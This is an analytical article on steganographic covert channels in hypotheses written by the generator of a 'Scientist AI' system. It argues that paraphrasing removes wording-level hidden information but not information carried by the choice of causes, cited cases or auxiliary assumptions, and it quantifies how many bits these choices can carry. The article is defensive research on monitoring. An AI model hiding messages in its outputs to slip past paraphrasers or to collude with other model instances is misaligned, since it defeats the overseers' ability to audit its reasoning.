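# Hidden information in the content of machine-written scientific hypotheses, and why paraphrasing does not remove it

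## What is a theory generator, and why would anyone paraphrase its hypotheses?

A theory generator is the part of an AI system that takes in measurements, documents or other observations and proposes hypotheses to explain them, usually in sentences a person can read. A separate part, the estimator, estimates how probable each hypothesis is. The data rarely determine every detail of a hypothesis. Two hypotheses can fit the same observations equally well but differ in a supporting assumption, in the example they cite, or in the order of their clauses, and the generator has to choose one. Each choice can carry information to a reader who knows what to look for. Computer scientists call this a covert channel, meaning a way to pass information through an output that exists for another purpose. An obvious countermeasure is to have a second, trusted model paraphrase every hypothesis before anyone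 reads it, but this removes only some of the hidden information.

### The Scientist AI design

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and colleagues (2025), gave a detailed plan for a system of this kind in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but leave acting to others, as an alternative to AI agents, which act in the world to reach goals. They feared that a highly capable agent might acquire goals its makers never chose, such as self-preservation, and resist correction.

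The design proposed by Bengio and his co-authors has two components. A world model generates causal theories, which are sets of statements about what causes what, in natural or formal language. An inference machine then takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. They illustrate the division of labour with the example of wet grass. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained, but much harder to say how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet, because one has to consider everything else that could have wetted it, such as snow, sleet or a sprinkler. Here the world model supplies the possible causes, and the inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that it rained.

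The system weighs theories by Bayes' rule. The probability of a theory given the data is proportional to how well it predicts the data, multiplied by a prior that favours short theories by halving with every extra bit of length. The system samples many theories and averages their predictions instead of choosing the single best one, so if two explanations are equally good and only one implies danger, the answer still reflects that danger. This is a sensible precaution against overconfidence, but it also means that the same data can yield different theories on different runs, and a covert channel can use that variation to carry information.

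LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has since described the parts differently. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator". The generator produces hypotheses and lines of argument, while the estimator produces only probabilities. In their view, only the estimator has to be highly neutral. The generator may sometimes put forward misleading or even self-serving arguments, provided the estimator can assess them impartially. They take the idea from the theory of proof systems, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful prover that nobody has to trust.

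Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most technical version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call the estimator the "Predictor" and the generator the "Explainer". LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the Explainer to a scientist proposing a theory. For a given question, the Explainer samples a small set of relevant statements, the Predictor assigns them probabilities, and the system can average over several such sets to reach its answer. This corresponds only loosely to the 2025 design, in which the theories made up the world model. In LawZero's newer account, much of the causal knowledge is implicit in the estimator, and the generator draws it out a piece at a time. LawZero is still building the system, so all of this describes a design.

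### What readable hypotheses are for

The designers want the hypotheses in readable language so that people can oversee the system. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues made it a core safety requirement that humans understand why the system reaches its conclusions. A user should be able to ask for the reasons behind any step of a justification, and then for the reasons behind those, much as scientists do when they review each other's work. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if predictions have to pass through an explicit causal model whose variables are defined by ordinary words in their ordinary senses, the reasons for those predictions would have to be visible even if the estimator had unstated preferences. They expect this to make goals "harder to hide". LawZero's *Research* page describes the system's predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable".

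This is a good argument, but it covers only what a hypothesis claims. Someone who reads "The grass is wet because it rained overnight" can check a rain gauge. The gauge can't explain why the generator wrote that sentence instead of "It rained overnight, so the grass is wet", or why it mentioned rain and left out an equally probable sprinkler. A hypothesis can be clear, true and well supported and still carry a hidden message for someone who holds the key. Whether it does depends on how the generator chose among all the texts it could have written, and the reader sees only the one it wrote.

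### The prisoners and the warden

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in innocent text so that no one notices it is there. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, traces the scientific study of the subject to 1983, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape. The warden monitors their only channel of communication and will put both in solitary confinement if he finds anything in cipher. Encryption would hide what their letters say but reveal that they have a secret, so they need letters that look ordinary. One old trick is to spell out the secret with the first character of each sentence of a love letter.

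A warden can alter messages as well as read them, and cryptographers call one who does so an active warden. During the Second World War, postal censors crossed out long strings of digits and often deleted harmless-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random, in case they contained hidden messages.

With a theory generator in Alice's place, the people who oversee it become the warden. One feature of the story does not carry over, which is that Alice and Bob are plotting. The sender in a covert channel is whatever puts the hidden information in, and the receiver is whatever can read it, and neither needs to have intentions. Suppose a generator picks up a habit during training of naming the cause first when the evidence is thin. An estimator that trains on the generator's sentences could come to give lower probabilities to sentences built that way. Information would then pass between them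 through word order, though nobody had arranged it. (Whether a generator would ever have reason to send anything is a separate question.)

Careful reading is no general defence. Hopper and colleagues proved that two parties who share a secret key can hide messages so well that no efficient warden can tell them from ordinary traffic, as long as the ordinary traffic is unpredictable enough. They also proved that hidden messages can survive a warden with limited power to alter the text. Both results assume that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. Much of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. The proofs also require a sender who can rewind and draw fresh innocent messages at will. Hopper and colleagues warn that a human writer may not be able to do this, but an operator can restart a language model from the same prompt as often as he likes.

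### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Bits measure how much information such a channel can carry. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the two sentences about the grass, the order of the clauses can carry 1 bit if the generator names the rain first half the time and the wet grass first the other half.

Now suppose the generator names the wet grass first nine times in ten. A reader can mostly guess the order beforehand, so seeing it tells him less on average. Entropy puts a number on this average. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, and the entropy is the mean over the possible outcomes:

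H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

The usual order, with probability 0.9, carries 0.15 bits, and the unusual order, with probability 0.1, carries 3.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. If the generator always used the same order, the entropy of that choice would be zero and the order could carry no information. The entropies of independent choices add up, so ten choices between two equally likely options carry 10 bits, enough to identify one of 1,024 messages.

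Entropy measures the room a choice offers. How much of a given secret is actually in that room is a matter of mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(M; C) = H(M) − H(M | C)

Here M is the secret, C is the visible choice, and H(M | C) is the uncertainty about M that remains once the reader has seen C. Let M be a yes-or-no fact with even odds. If the clause order always tracks M, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the order matches M 90% of the time, whichever value M has, the reader learns 0.53 bits and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. If the generator picks either order with equal probability regardless of M, the mutual information is zero, even though the entropy of the order is still 1 bit. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the choice, so an overseer who knows that entropy can put an upper limit on the amount of hidden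 information without decoding it.

### What LawZero's texts say about hidden content

Bengio and colleagues have considered hidden content, though mostly of another sort. In 2025 they addressed the worry that some theories might explain the data and also encode hidden directives. They answered that the directives would make a theory longer and so lower its prior probability. Ten extra bits would cut that probability by a factor of 1,024, and elaborate instructions would need many more than ten. Working through the hidden plan would also use computation that the system needs for accurate predictions. They add that the threat needs more research.

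The reply works well against content that somebody adds to a theory, but it does not apply to a choice between two theories of the same length that predict the data equally well, because the prior treats them alike. Ten evenly balanced choices of that kind carry 10 bits without lowering the theory's prior probability, whereas appending the same 10 bits as an instruction would lower it by that factor of 1,024. A generator that samples theories by chance in exactly the right proportions sends no message, but the theorem of Hopper and colleagues implies that an efficient observer may be unable to distinguish its choices from ones that follow a secret key.

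The 2026 paper comes closer in places. Bengio and colleagues discuss a "divergent hidden meaning", where the model might interpret a statement differently from people. They expect training to discourage this, since one interpretation has to make sense of paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements at once. They also consider a malicious process in the Predictor's weights that gives plausible explanations while understating risks, and argue that its errors would be rare because they would have to be coordinated. They concede that a model could hold beliefs it cannot express in statements. These passages deal with what the statements mean and whether the probabilities are honest. The safeguards they describe are not aimed at a message carried by the choice among equally good, honestly stated hypotheses.

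### Who could be on the receiving end

The estimator is the most obvious possible receiver of hidden information, because it has to read what the generator writes. In the 2026 design it also learns from the generator's statements during training, so the two could develop a shared habit. That would be a problem, since LawZero allows the generator to be untrustworthy because the estimator is neutral. An estimator that responds to phrasing as well as content is no longer fully neutral.

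Later runs of the generator are another possibility. The 2025 plan gives the system no memory from one question to the next, and Bengio and colleagues warn that feeding its outputs back into later queries could turn it into an agent. But scientists test and publish hypotheses, and Bengio and colleagues allow the observed consequences of the system's outputs to enter the dataset of a later training run as ordinary records. A published hypothesis could return by that route with its wording intact.

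Other models may also read the hypotheses. Both papers describe using one instance of the system to check whether another's answers are safe to release. Copies of one model have the same training, so they might read a text in the same way without any prior agreement. The 2025 paper specifically calls for study of collusion between instances of the same system, and the 2026 paper leaves the safety of several interacting Predictors to future work.

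LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) names hypothesis generation as an intended use, in fields from medicine to cybersecurity, so a great many people could also read these hypotheses. Nearly all of them would take a hypothesis at face value, but someone who had tampered with the training data could look for hidden information in it.

### The paraphraser

A paraphraser is a trusted model that rewrites a text in other words while keeping its meaning. It is an active warden, like the wartime censor, but it replaces sentences instead of striking them out. It would sit between the generator and everything that receives the generator's output, including the estimator, during both training and use, and any archive that later runs might draw on. If it paraphrased only the copies meant for people, the estimator would still read the original wording.

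The pipeline that Bengio and colleagues set out in 2026, which runs from preparing the data through prediction to release, has no paraphrasing step. They do suggest using paraphrases to test whether the Predictor understands what it reads, since it should give consistent answers when a question is reworded or translated. A Predictor that passed this test perfectly could not pick up a message from wording alone, but the test would not stop other receivers from doing so.

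A paraphraser might turn "The grass is wet because it rained overnight" into "Overnight rain left the grass wet". If it chooses its word order independently of the original, any information carried by the original order is lost. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) has an appendix on the limits of paraphrasing. A faithful paraphraser cannot replace the rain with a sprinkler, because that would be a different hypothesis.

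## Why does paraphrasing leave some hidden information in place?

A meaning class is the set of all texts that say the same thing. "The grass is wet because it rained overnight" and "Overnight rain left the grass wet" belong to the same class, while "The grass is wet because the sprinkler ran" belongs to another. A generator that writes a hypothesis chooses both a meaning class and a text within it. A wording-level channel hides information in the choice of text, and a meaning-level channel hides it in the choice of class. Paraphrasing can close the wording-level channel, but it leaves the meaning-level channel open because a paraphrase must stay in the same class.

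### The argument from meaning classes

An ideal paraphraser would read a hypothesis, work out its meaning class, and return a random member of that class without regard to the original wording.

Suppose the generator can choose among four sentences about wet grass. Each names either rain or the sprinkler as the cause, and puts either the cause or the wet grass first. If all four are equally likely, the choice can carry 2 bits. The paraphraser then picks the clause order at random, which erases the bit carried by the order. It keeps the cause, so the other bit remains.

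The same reasoning works for any number of texts. Let M be the secret, T the text, K its meaning class and W the wording chosen within that class. The information that the text carries about the secret splits into two parts:

I(M; T) = I(M; K) + I(M; W | K)

The left-hand term on the right side is what the meaning class reveals. The other is what the wording adds for someone who already knows the class. The ideal paraphraser replaces W with a fresh random choice that has no connection to M, which sets the wording term to zero. It leaves K alone, so for the paraphrased text T′:

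I(M; T′) = I(M; K)

A signal can depend jointly on the hypothesis's proposed cause and its clause order, so that neither reveals anything alone. Paraphrasing removes this kind of signal too, because it randomizes the clause order, and the receiver needs both.

People can use a paraphraser without knowing the code or even suspecting that there is one. This is an advantage over trying to detect hidden messages, which Hopper and colleagues showed can be infeasible. But a paraphraser has to preserve honest choices of cause, and if it can't distinguish them from coded ones, it has to preserve the coded ones too.

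If the paraphraser also replaced the cause in a hypothesis, the estimator would receive a hypothesis that the generator never proposed. To do this without harm, the paraphraser would have to identify which other hypotheses explain the data equally well. A trusted model that could do that could write the hypotheses itself, and the untrusted generator would be unnecessary.

The idea of sorting messages this way is older than language models. Anderson (1996), in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, used equivalence classes, sets whose members count as the same for some purpose, and connected them with compression. If two texts mean the same thing, a program that only has to preserve meaning can store just one of them. This removes the choice of wording that a wording-level channel would have used to hide information.

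Anderson also stated two conditions under which an active warden can block a hidden channel completely. The warden's model of the traffic must be at least as good as the prisoners', and the innocent content must separate cleanly from whatever carries the message. The warden can then overwrite the message with noise. An ideal paraphraser meets both conditions when the message is hidden in the wording, but fails the second when it is hidden in the meaning, because the innocent content is then what carries the message.

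Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), in *Information Hiding*, retell the story of a First World War censor who changed a cablegram from "Father is dead" to "Father is deceased". The reply was "Is Father dead or deceased?" The synonym had destroyed a signal carried by the choice of word, and the reply revealed that there had been one. If the signal had instead been that the father had died rather than recovered, the change would have left it intact.

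### How Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing

The best-known early evidence in favour of paraphrasing comes from Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They worried that a model might hide steps of its reasoning in its choice of words and read them back later in the same answer. Models of the time were poor at this, so Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs to hide and recover messages, which could call language models any number of times. They expected these programs to be stronger than anything a model of the time would do unaided, which would make the test conservative.

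In each trial, an encoder answered a question and hid a random string of bits in the answer. A paraphraser then rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the bits. A separate judge scored the answers before and after paraphrasing, because a hiding scheme that ruins the answer would probably not survive training, and a paraphraser that ruins it is useless. In most trials GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them. The weaker model was meant to represent one that people could trust because it could not read the hidden message and preserve it. The questions came from 256 varied instructions and 254 mathematics problems.

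The six schemes hid information in different choices the model was free to make. Two came from watermarking, which marks machine-written text by slightly shifting the odds of particular words. One varied the opening sentence, another had the model state an age, and another mostly ended up using invented acronyms and names. In the sixth, the model devised its own method.

Before paraphrasing, several schemes hid multiple bits per answer without noticeably harming quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced this to below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the acronyms and the self-devised schemes got more than 1 bit through, and they also damaged the answers most. Roger and Greenblatt added a filter for suspicious answers, which caught the blatant acronyms, but a version that avoided the filter still passed 2 bits on average. Their estimate counts each message as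 either fully recovered or fully lost, which tends to understate how much gets through, though two other estimates gave similar results.

In 2026, *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* reported that paraphrasing also defeated a channel that a language model had learned at the level of tokens, the word fragments that such models build text from. Paraphrasing raised the error rate in the hidden bits from 12.8% to 48.7%, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

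These are good results against wording-level channels, but they are much weaker evidence about channels that use meaning. The watermarks and the opening sentences used wording, while the ages and acronyms were content that the question had not called for. An ideal paraphraser would have to keep a stated age. Roger and Greenblatt also tried a paraphraser instructed to keep only what was relevant to the question, which allowed it to drop the age and made it partly an editor. Editing helps against padding, but the purpose of a hypothesis about wet grass is to state what made the grass wet, so no instruction about relevance would remove that cause.

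The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte is not a general limit on what can survive paraphrasing. At that rate, the 44-character sentence "The grass is wet because it rained overnight" would carry about 0.13 bits. But if rain and the sprinkler are equally likely to be chosen as the cause, the choice carries one bit, or roughly 23 bits per kilobyte, and an ideal paraphraser preserves all of it.

Roger and Greenblatt identified part of this problem in what they call "high entropy major choices", such as which example a model gives of an abstract concept. Even if a weak paraphraser detects that the example could be a signal, it may be unable to write an equally good answer using a different one. A large prime number in cryptographic code is a more extreme case, because the paraphraser may not be able to produce another.

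They attribute these failures to the paraphraser being weaker than the generator. That seems right for textbook illustrations, since a stronger model could replace one with another that works just as well. But a hypothesis often cites a case as evidence. If the generator writes that a drug damages the liver and cites one patient, even a stronger paraphraser would change the claim by substituting another patient.

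Another of their comparisons supports this. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases of GPT-4's answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage in quality. The quality was lower when GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote new reasoning and took only the final answer from GPT-4. Much of the stronger model's contribution was in the content of its reasoning, so a paraphraser that discarded this content for safety would also have removed the reason for using the stronger model.

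### Supraliminal channels

Long before this, cryptographers had found a use for content that a warden can't change. Craver (1998), in *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden*, considered two prisoners who had no chance to agree on a secret key before their arrest and whose warden can alter their letters. His solution added a second channel, which he called supraliminal, to the usual hidden one. The warden can see the information in this second channel but cannot modify it.

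The standard example is a short story in which the sequence of towns carries the message. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, point out that an author can build the features of real towns so thoroughly into the story that changing them would mean reworking the whole plot. The warden can read every place name and can pass or stop the story, but he can't quietly edit the message out. Petitcolas and colleagues say this turns an active warden into a passive one.

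A paraphraser is in the same position with a hypothesis. The causes and mechanisms correspond to the towns, and the explanation corresponds to the plot that connects them. In Craver's setting, though, the channel could carry information that the warden was free to read and understand, whereas a reader of the hypothesis sees the word "rain" without knowing that the generator's choice of rain means anything further.

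An overseer could reject a hypothesis instead of paraphrasing it, but when the hypothesis is true and well supported, he has no grounds to do so, and rejecting it would lose a good explanation.

Anderson and Petitcolas thought the story of the towns more contrived than practical, and offered it in 1998 mainly as proof that such a channel can exist. That was fair for human correspondents, since somebody has to write a convincing story around an awkward list of places. Craver, Li and Yu, in *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*, later named the automatic generation of natural-looking content as the chief engineering problem for these channels. They avoided it by using material that a computer already generates partly at random, such as animated backdrops in video calls, so that nobody has to alter anything natural. A theory generator that samples its hypotheses also produces content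 partly at random, and it is built to write fluent text around a chosen cause, so it can easily do the writing that was difficult in the 1998 proposal.

Supraliminal channels are usually slow. Crawford and Aycock (2009), in *Supraliminal Audio Steganography*, describe them as often too slow for anything beyond exchanging public keys, which two parties can then use to set up a faster hidden channel. They seem slow in audio and video because the fine detail of a recording can hide far more than the few bits carried by its subject matter. Whether the rate is also low for hypotheses depends on how many acceptable hypotheses the data leave open.

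### Structural, syntactic and semantic channels

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, by Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, divides text channels more finely, by where the signal is hidden. A structural channel uses formatting, such as extra spaces, or the way characters are represented, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one. A syntactic channel uses words and phrasing without changing the meaning, such as choosing "big" or "large". A semantic channel uses what the text says, including which facts it mentions and how it frames them.

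| Channel | What varies | Example in a hypothesis | After ideal paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Formatting and characters | One space or two after a full stop | Gone |
| Syntactic | Words and phrasing | "It rained overnight" or "there was rain overnight" | Gone |
| Semantic | What the text says | Rain or a sprinkler | Intact |

Structural and syntactic channels are both wording-level channels, and semantic channels are meaning-level ones. Separating the two wording-level kinds is useful because the defences against them differ. A simple program can normalise spaces and characters more reliably than a language model can, but normalising synonyms requires a model that understands them.

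Anwar and colleagues similarly conclude that a paraphraser that loses nothing must, by definition, preserve semantic channels. They were criticising a test for hidden reasoning in which researchers train one copy of a model on original reasoning and another on paraphrased reasoning, then compare the two. If both copies do equally well, the original reasoning may have contained no hidden code, or the code may have survived the paraphrasing. The test requires a paraphraser that keeps the meaning and destroys the signal, which is impossible when the signal is in the meaning. In their experiments, semantic channels survived even aggressive rewriting almost untouched.

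### Real paraphrasers do change meaning

Every real paraphraser changes some of the meaning, and these mistakes might accidentally scramble a signal carried by that meaning. Anwar and colleagues paraphrased summaries of loan applications using two sets of instructions, a mild one and an aggressive one that told the model to disrupt every possible hidden channel. They then used a language model to compare 600 originals with their paraphrases. By this measure, the mild instructions damaged the content in about 3% of cases and the aggressive ones in 16%.

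Paraphrasing did some serious damage. It changed "$11,457" to "more than $11,000" and 12 years to a decade and a half. It also turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, a twelvefold error. "Full-time" became "permanent", and some paraphrases added new claims.

This does little to close the channel. Even if each hypothesis carried a binary signal and every one of those 16% of alterations flipped it, the receiver would still learn about 0.37 bits from each hypothesis instead of 1, and could recover the rest by looking for the same signal in several hypotheses. In practice, most alterations would leave the signal intact. For example, a paraphraser that garbles an expense figure doesn't change the overall slant of the summary. Anderson similarly argued that wardens who can add only limited noise to a channel bound up with the content can reduce its rate but not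 shut it down.

The errors also skew toward approval. Anwar and colleagues had a model decide loan applications from 2,000 summaries that contained no hidden code. After aggressive paraphrasing, the model's accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on applications that should succeed, but dropped from 67% to 59% on those that should fail. Vaguer language had obscured the high expenses and poor cash flow that counted against an applicant. An estimator that reads aggressively paraphrased hypotheses could be misled in the same way, even if they contain no hidden message.

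Paraphrasing can remove hidden information when it damages the text by making a number less precise. Rounding "$11,457" to "more than $11,000" removes the last digits and anything hidden in them. But if overseers want to limit precision, a stated rule that applies to every number is safer than hoping for a careless paraphrase.

Real paraphrasers also keep wording that they should have replaced. Between 46% and 74% of the adjacent word pairs in the mild paraphrases came straight from the original, so these paraphrases were far from random picks out of the meaning class. The equation for the ideal paraphraser therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound for a real one, because errors of meaning can reduce the surviving information below I(M; K) and leftover wording can raise it above.

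### The line between wording and meaning

A more awkward objection is that meaning classes may not exist, at least not with clear boundaries. Anderson and Petitcolas noticed that in a series of images, each can differ imperceptibly from the next while the first and last are plainly different. The same is true of sentences. "Rain almost certainly wet the grass" is close to "Rain very probably wet the grass", which is close to "Rain probably wet the grass", and a few more steps lead to "Rain may have wet the grass". Most readers would accept each step as a paraphrase, but nobody would accept the last sentence as a paraphrase of the first. Equivalence classes require that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, and paraphrase doesn't meet that requirement here.

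Clause order and emphasis lie near the blurred boundary between syntax and meaning. "The grass is wet because it rained overnight" explains why the grass is wet, while "It rained overnight, so the grass is wet" reports the rain and draws a consequence. The facts are the same, so a paraphraser told to preserve facts may swap one sentence for the other, while one told to preserve emphasis may not. Anwar and colleagues count the choice between active and passive voice as syntactic, and even their mild paraphraser removed it. They count the choice of which approach to try first in a piece of mathematical reasoning as semantic, though both choices are partly about order.

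Sometimes the paraphraser can't tell whether a choice affects the meaning. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of swapping two consecutive function calls in a program, which may be harmless or may break the program. It can take a deep understanding of the code to know which. Similarly, when a hypothesis lists three contributing causes, the order may be arbitrary or may run from most to least important. A careful paraphraser that doesn't know should keep the order, and any information hidden in it then survives.

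Equivalence could instead be defined by purpose. Anderson gave the example of a mapmaker who draws a small map from a large one and must choose, more or less arbitrarily, which details of a jagged coastline to keep. He treated two maps with different details as equivalent if either would serve the purpose. Similarly, two hypotheses might count as equivalent if they lead to the same predictions, even if one includes a detail that the other omits. A rewriter using this broader definition could remove more hidden information than an ordinary paraphraser does, but it would need to know what the hypothesis is for, because a detail that is irrelevant to one question may matter for another.

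The line between wording and meaning is unclear, but this affects how much hidden information survives paraphrasing more than it affects the argument that some does. Wherever overseers draw the line, paraphrasing preserves the differences they count as differences in meaning, and any line that a scientist would accept separates rain from a sprinkler. In doubtful cases, it is safer to assume that a choice survives until a test on the actual paraphraser shows that it doesn't.

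## Which choices in a hypothesis can carry information?

A theory generator, like a scientist writing up a hypothesis, has to make many choices that the data don't determine. It chooses which supporting assumptions to state, which cases to cite, how precisely to give numbers and which point to put first. Each of these choices can carry information to a reader who holds the key.

If the data allow N versions of a hypothesis, the choice among them can carry at most log₂(N) bits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a simple example of data that leave a question open. Someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She can't have bought six oranges, but she might have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. If she bought some of each, four baskets are possible, so a generator that had to propose one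 could pass 2 bits through its choice.

Most scientific hypotheses leave far more choices open. One example is the claim that phosphorus run-off after heavy rain causes algal blooms in lakes. Rain washes fertiliser off fields, streams carry its phosphorus into a lake, and algae feed on it and multiply until the water turns green. Suppose a generator has records of 20 lakes where this happened and writes a hypothesis with five clauses, two numerical thresholds, three of those lakes as examples and up to six further assumptions. The details are fictional, but the same arithmetic applies to a real hypothesis.

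### What a machine-written theory contains

*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory generator called Theorizer. Given a question, it retrieves up to 100 papers, extracts the relevant findings and prompts a language model to propose theories that account for them. Jansen and colleagues used it to produce 2,856 theories, some from the language model's memory alone and others with the help of 13,744 papers.

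Each theory has a name, a description and usually one or two laws. A law states a relationship in words or as an equation. It also has a scope, which covers the conditions and known exceptions, and a list of supporting evidence.

One published example is a theory about tutoring software built on language models. Its law is that students are more engaged and motivated when the software simulates several characters, such as a teacher, an assistant and classmates, than when it simulates only one. The theory includes two exceptions: the extra characters may help learning less when the task is mainly assessment, and they may not motivate students with social anxiety. It then lists five pieces of evidence, some with exact percentages.

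All four kinds of choice are present here: supporting assumptions (the exceptions), cases (the studies), the number of digits in the percentages, and the order of the items. Theorizer had to make these choices, but there is no sign that it hid anything in them.

### Auxiliary assumptions

An auxiliary assumption is one that a hypothesis includes besides its main claim. Scientists can't do without them. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis has no observable consequences by itself. Someone who predicts that phosphorus run-off will turn a lake green must also assume that the lake is warm enough for algae to grow, that nothing else limits them and that the water samples represent the lake. If no bloom appears, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the observation doesn't show which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later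 extended this argument from physics to all knowledge, and it became known as the Duhem–Quine thesis.

Even the best scientists can't always tell which assumption to change. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. That explanation failed, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later accounted for the orbit.

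Two honest scientists with the same data can attach different assumptions to the same claim. They may also share an assumption but differ over whether to state it. Someone writing for lake ecologists might leave out the effect of cold water because her readers already know it, while someone writing for farmers might include it.

The generator in the lake example can state or omit each of these six assumptions:

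| Optional assumption | Prediction that depends on it |
|---|---|
| The algae lacked phosphorus, not nitrogen | Nitrogen alone causes no bloom |
| Cold water prevents blooms | Heavy winter rain causes no bloom |
| The lake bed releases little phosphorus | Phosphorus stays low in dry years |
| Manure has the same effect as fertiliser | Lakes near cattle farms bloom too |
| The farmers used fertiliser to raise their yields | None |
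| The rain clouds formed over the sea | None |

Six yes-or-no choices give 2⁶ = 64 versions of the hypothesis, which can carry at most 6 bits. The maximum would be higher if an assumption could take several forms. For example, a generator that could omit the assumption about cold water or include it with one of three temperature limits would have four options, so that choice could carry up to 2 bits instead of 1.

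A faithful paraphraser preserves all of these choices. In the experiments with loan summaries in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, the paraphraser had to keep every detail, even "useless steps", under the mild instructions. The aggressive instructions allowed much freer rewording but still required it to keep every fact, claim and nuance. Under either set of instructions, the detail that the clouds formed over the sea would stay in the hypothesis.

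Overseers can also miss such choices if they compare only main claims. Jansen and colleagues had a language model judge whether pairs of laws were duplicates. In one pair, both laws stated that language models store facts as overlapping patterns spread across the network. One added that the patterns form a hierarchy, and the other that the network stores each fact redundantly. The judge listed both additions as essential differences but still called the laws duplicates because they shared a central claim. A generator could write either law and get the same verdict, and a paraphraser would preserve that choice.

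The figure of 64 is probably too high in practice. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that people draw overly dramatic conclusions from Duhem and Quine, because many ways of adjusting a theory are logically possible but far fewer are reasonable. Similarly, a version of the lake hypothesis that mentions the origin of the clouds but omits the lack of phosphorus would strike an ecologist as odd, so a hidden channel that needed to look natural might have to exclude it.

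The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty with Laudan's reply: Quine counted the standards of good reasoning among the beliefs people can revise. This is a serious problem for a general theory of knowledge, but it matters less to an overseer, who only needs to know which versions would pass under the standards scientists apply now.

### Predictively idle assumptions

The last two assumptions in the table are predictively idle, meaning that removing them changes none of the hypothesis's predictions. The farmers' reasons for using fertiliser don't affect whether the lakes turn green.

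Newton believed that the universe as a whole was at rest, but his theory makes the same predictions if everything is moving at a constant velocity. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used this example to show that theories can make different claims and still agree on everything anyone could observe. Because there are infinitely many possible velocities, an assumption about the speed of the universe could carry any number of bits if its author wrote enough digits, without changing the theory's predictions.

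Evidence for a hypothesis doesn't show which of its parts are irrelevant. Fitelson (2002), in *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction*, describes an awkward consequence of simple accounts of evidence. On these accounts, an observation that supports a hypothesis also supports that hypothesis joined to any other statement, however irrelevant.

Suppose that new records raise the probability of the lake hypothesis from 0.3 to 0.6. If we add the assumption that the clouds formed over the sea, with a probability of 0.5 whatever happens in the lakes, the probability of the combined hypothesis also doubles, from 0.15 to 0.3. Anyone who checks only whether the records support the combined hypothesis will therefore find that they do.

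The estimator in a Scientist AI would assign a lower probability to the hypothesis with the idle assumption, 0.3 instead of 0.6. But the size of this penalty depends on how doubtful the assumption is. If it is 99% certain that the farmers wanted higher yields, adding that assumption only lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.594. A prior that favours short theories would also penalise the extra words, but only for their length.

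Whether an assumption is idle depends on which predictions matter and what every reader already believes. The assumption about the clouds' origin would no longer be idle if the hypothesis also had to predict the chemistry of the rainwater. The assumption about the effect of cold water would be idle if every reader already believed it, since they would make the same predictions without being told.

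The term "idle" is more useful if it applies only to what a hypothesis adds to its main claim. Taken to its extreme, the definition would make nearly everything in a hypothesis idle. *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (Stanford, 2023) discusses the "Craigian reduction" of a theory, which consists of all its observable consequences and nothing else. The reduction makes the same observable predictions as the full theory but leaves out any account of the hidden workings behind them, and a theory generator exists to supply such accounts.

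The other four assumptions in the table do change predictions, so evidence could eventually settle them. Until someone collects that evidence, the generator can choose them almost as freely as the idle ones. For example, the tutoring theory's exception for assessment tasks makes a testable prediction, but Jansen and colleagues found no tests of it in the 14 papers they searched from the second half of 2025. Theorizer could have omitted that exception, or written a different one, without contradicting any result in those papers.

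### Illustrative cases

The generator has 20 lakes to choose from and cites three. The number of ways to choose k cases from n, ignoring their order, is

C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!)

where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. For three lakes out of 20 this is (20 × 19 × 18) / 6 = 1,140, and log₂(1,140) is about 10.2 bits. So naming three lakes can carry more than all six assumptions put together. If the order in which the hypothesis names them is also free, that adds another 2.6 bits.

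The choice of lakes can carry more information when there are more to choose from. With 40 lakes, the choice of three could carry 13.3 bits. Citing more lakes also increases the capacity, but only up to a point. Choosing 10 lakes out of 20 can carry 17.5 bits, while citing all 20 carries none, because there is only one way to do it. If the generator can also vary how many lakes it cites, it can pick any subset of the 20, and the limit is 20 bits.

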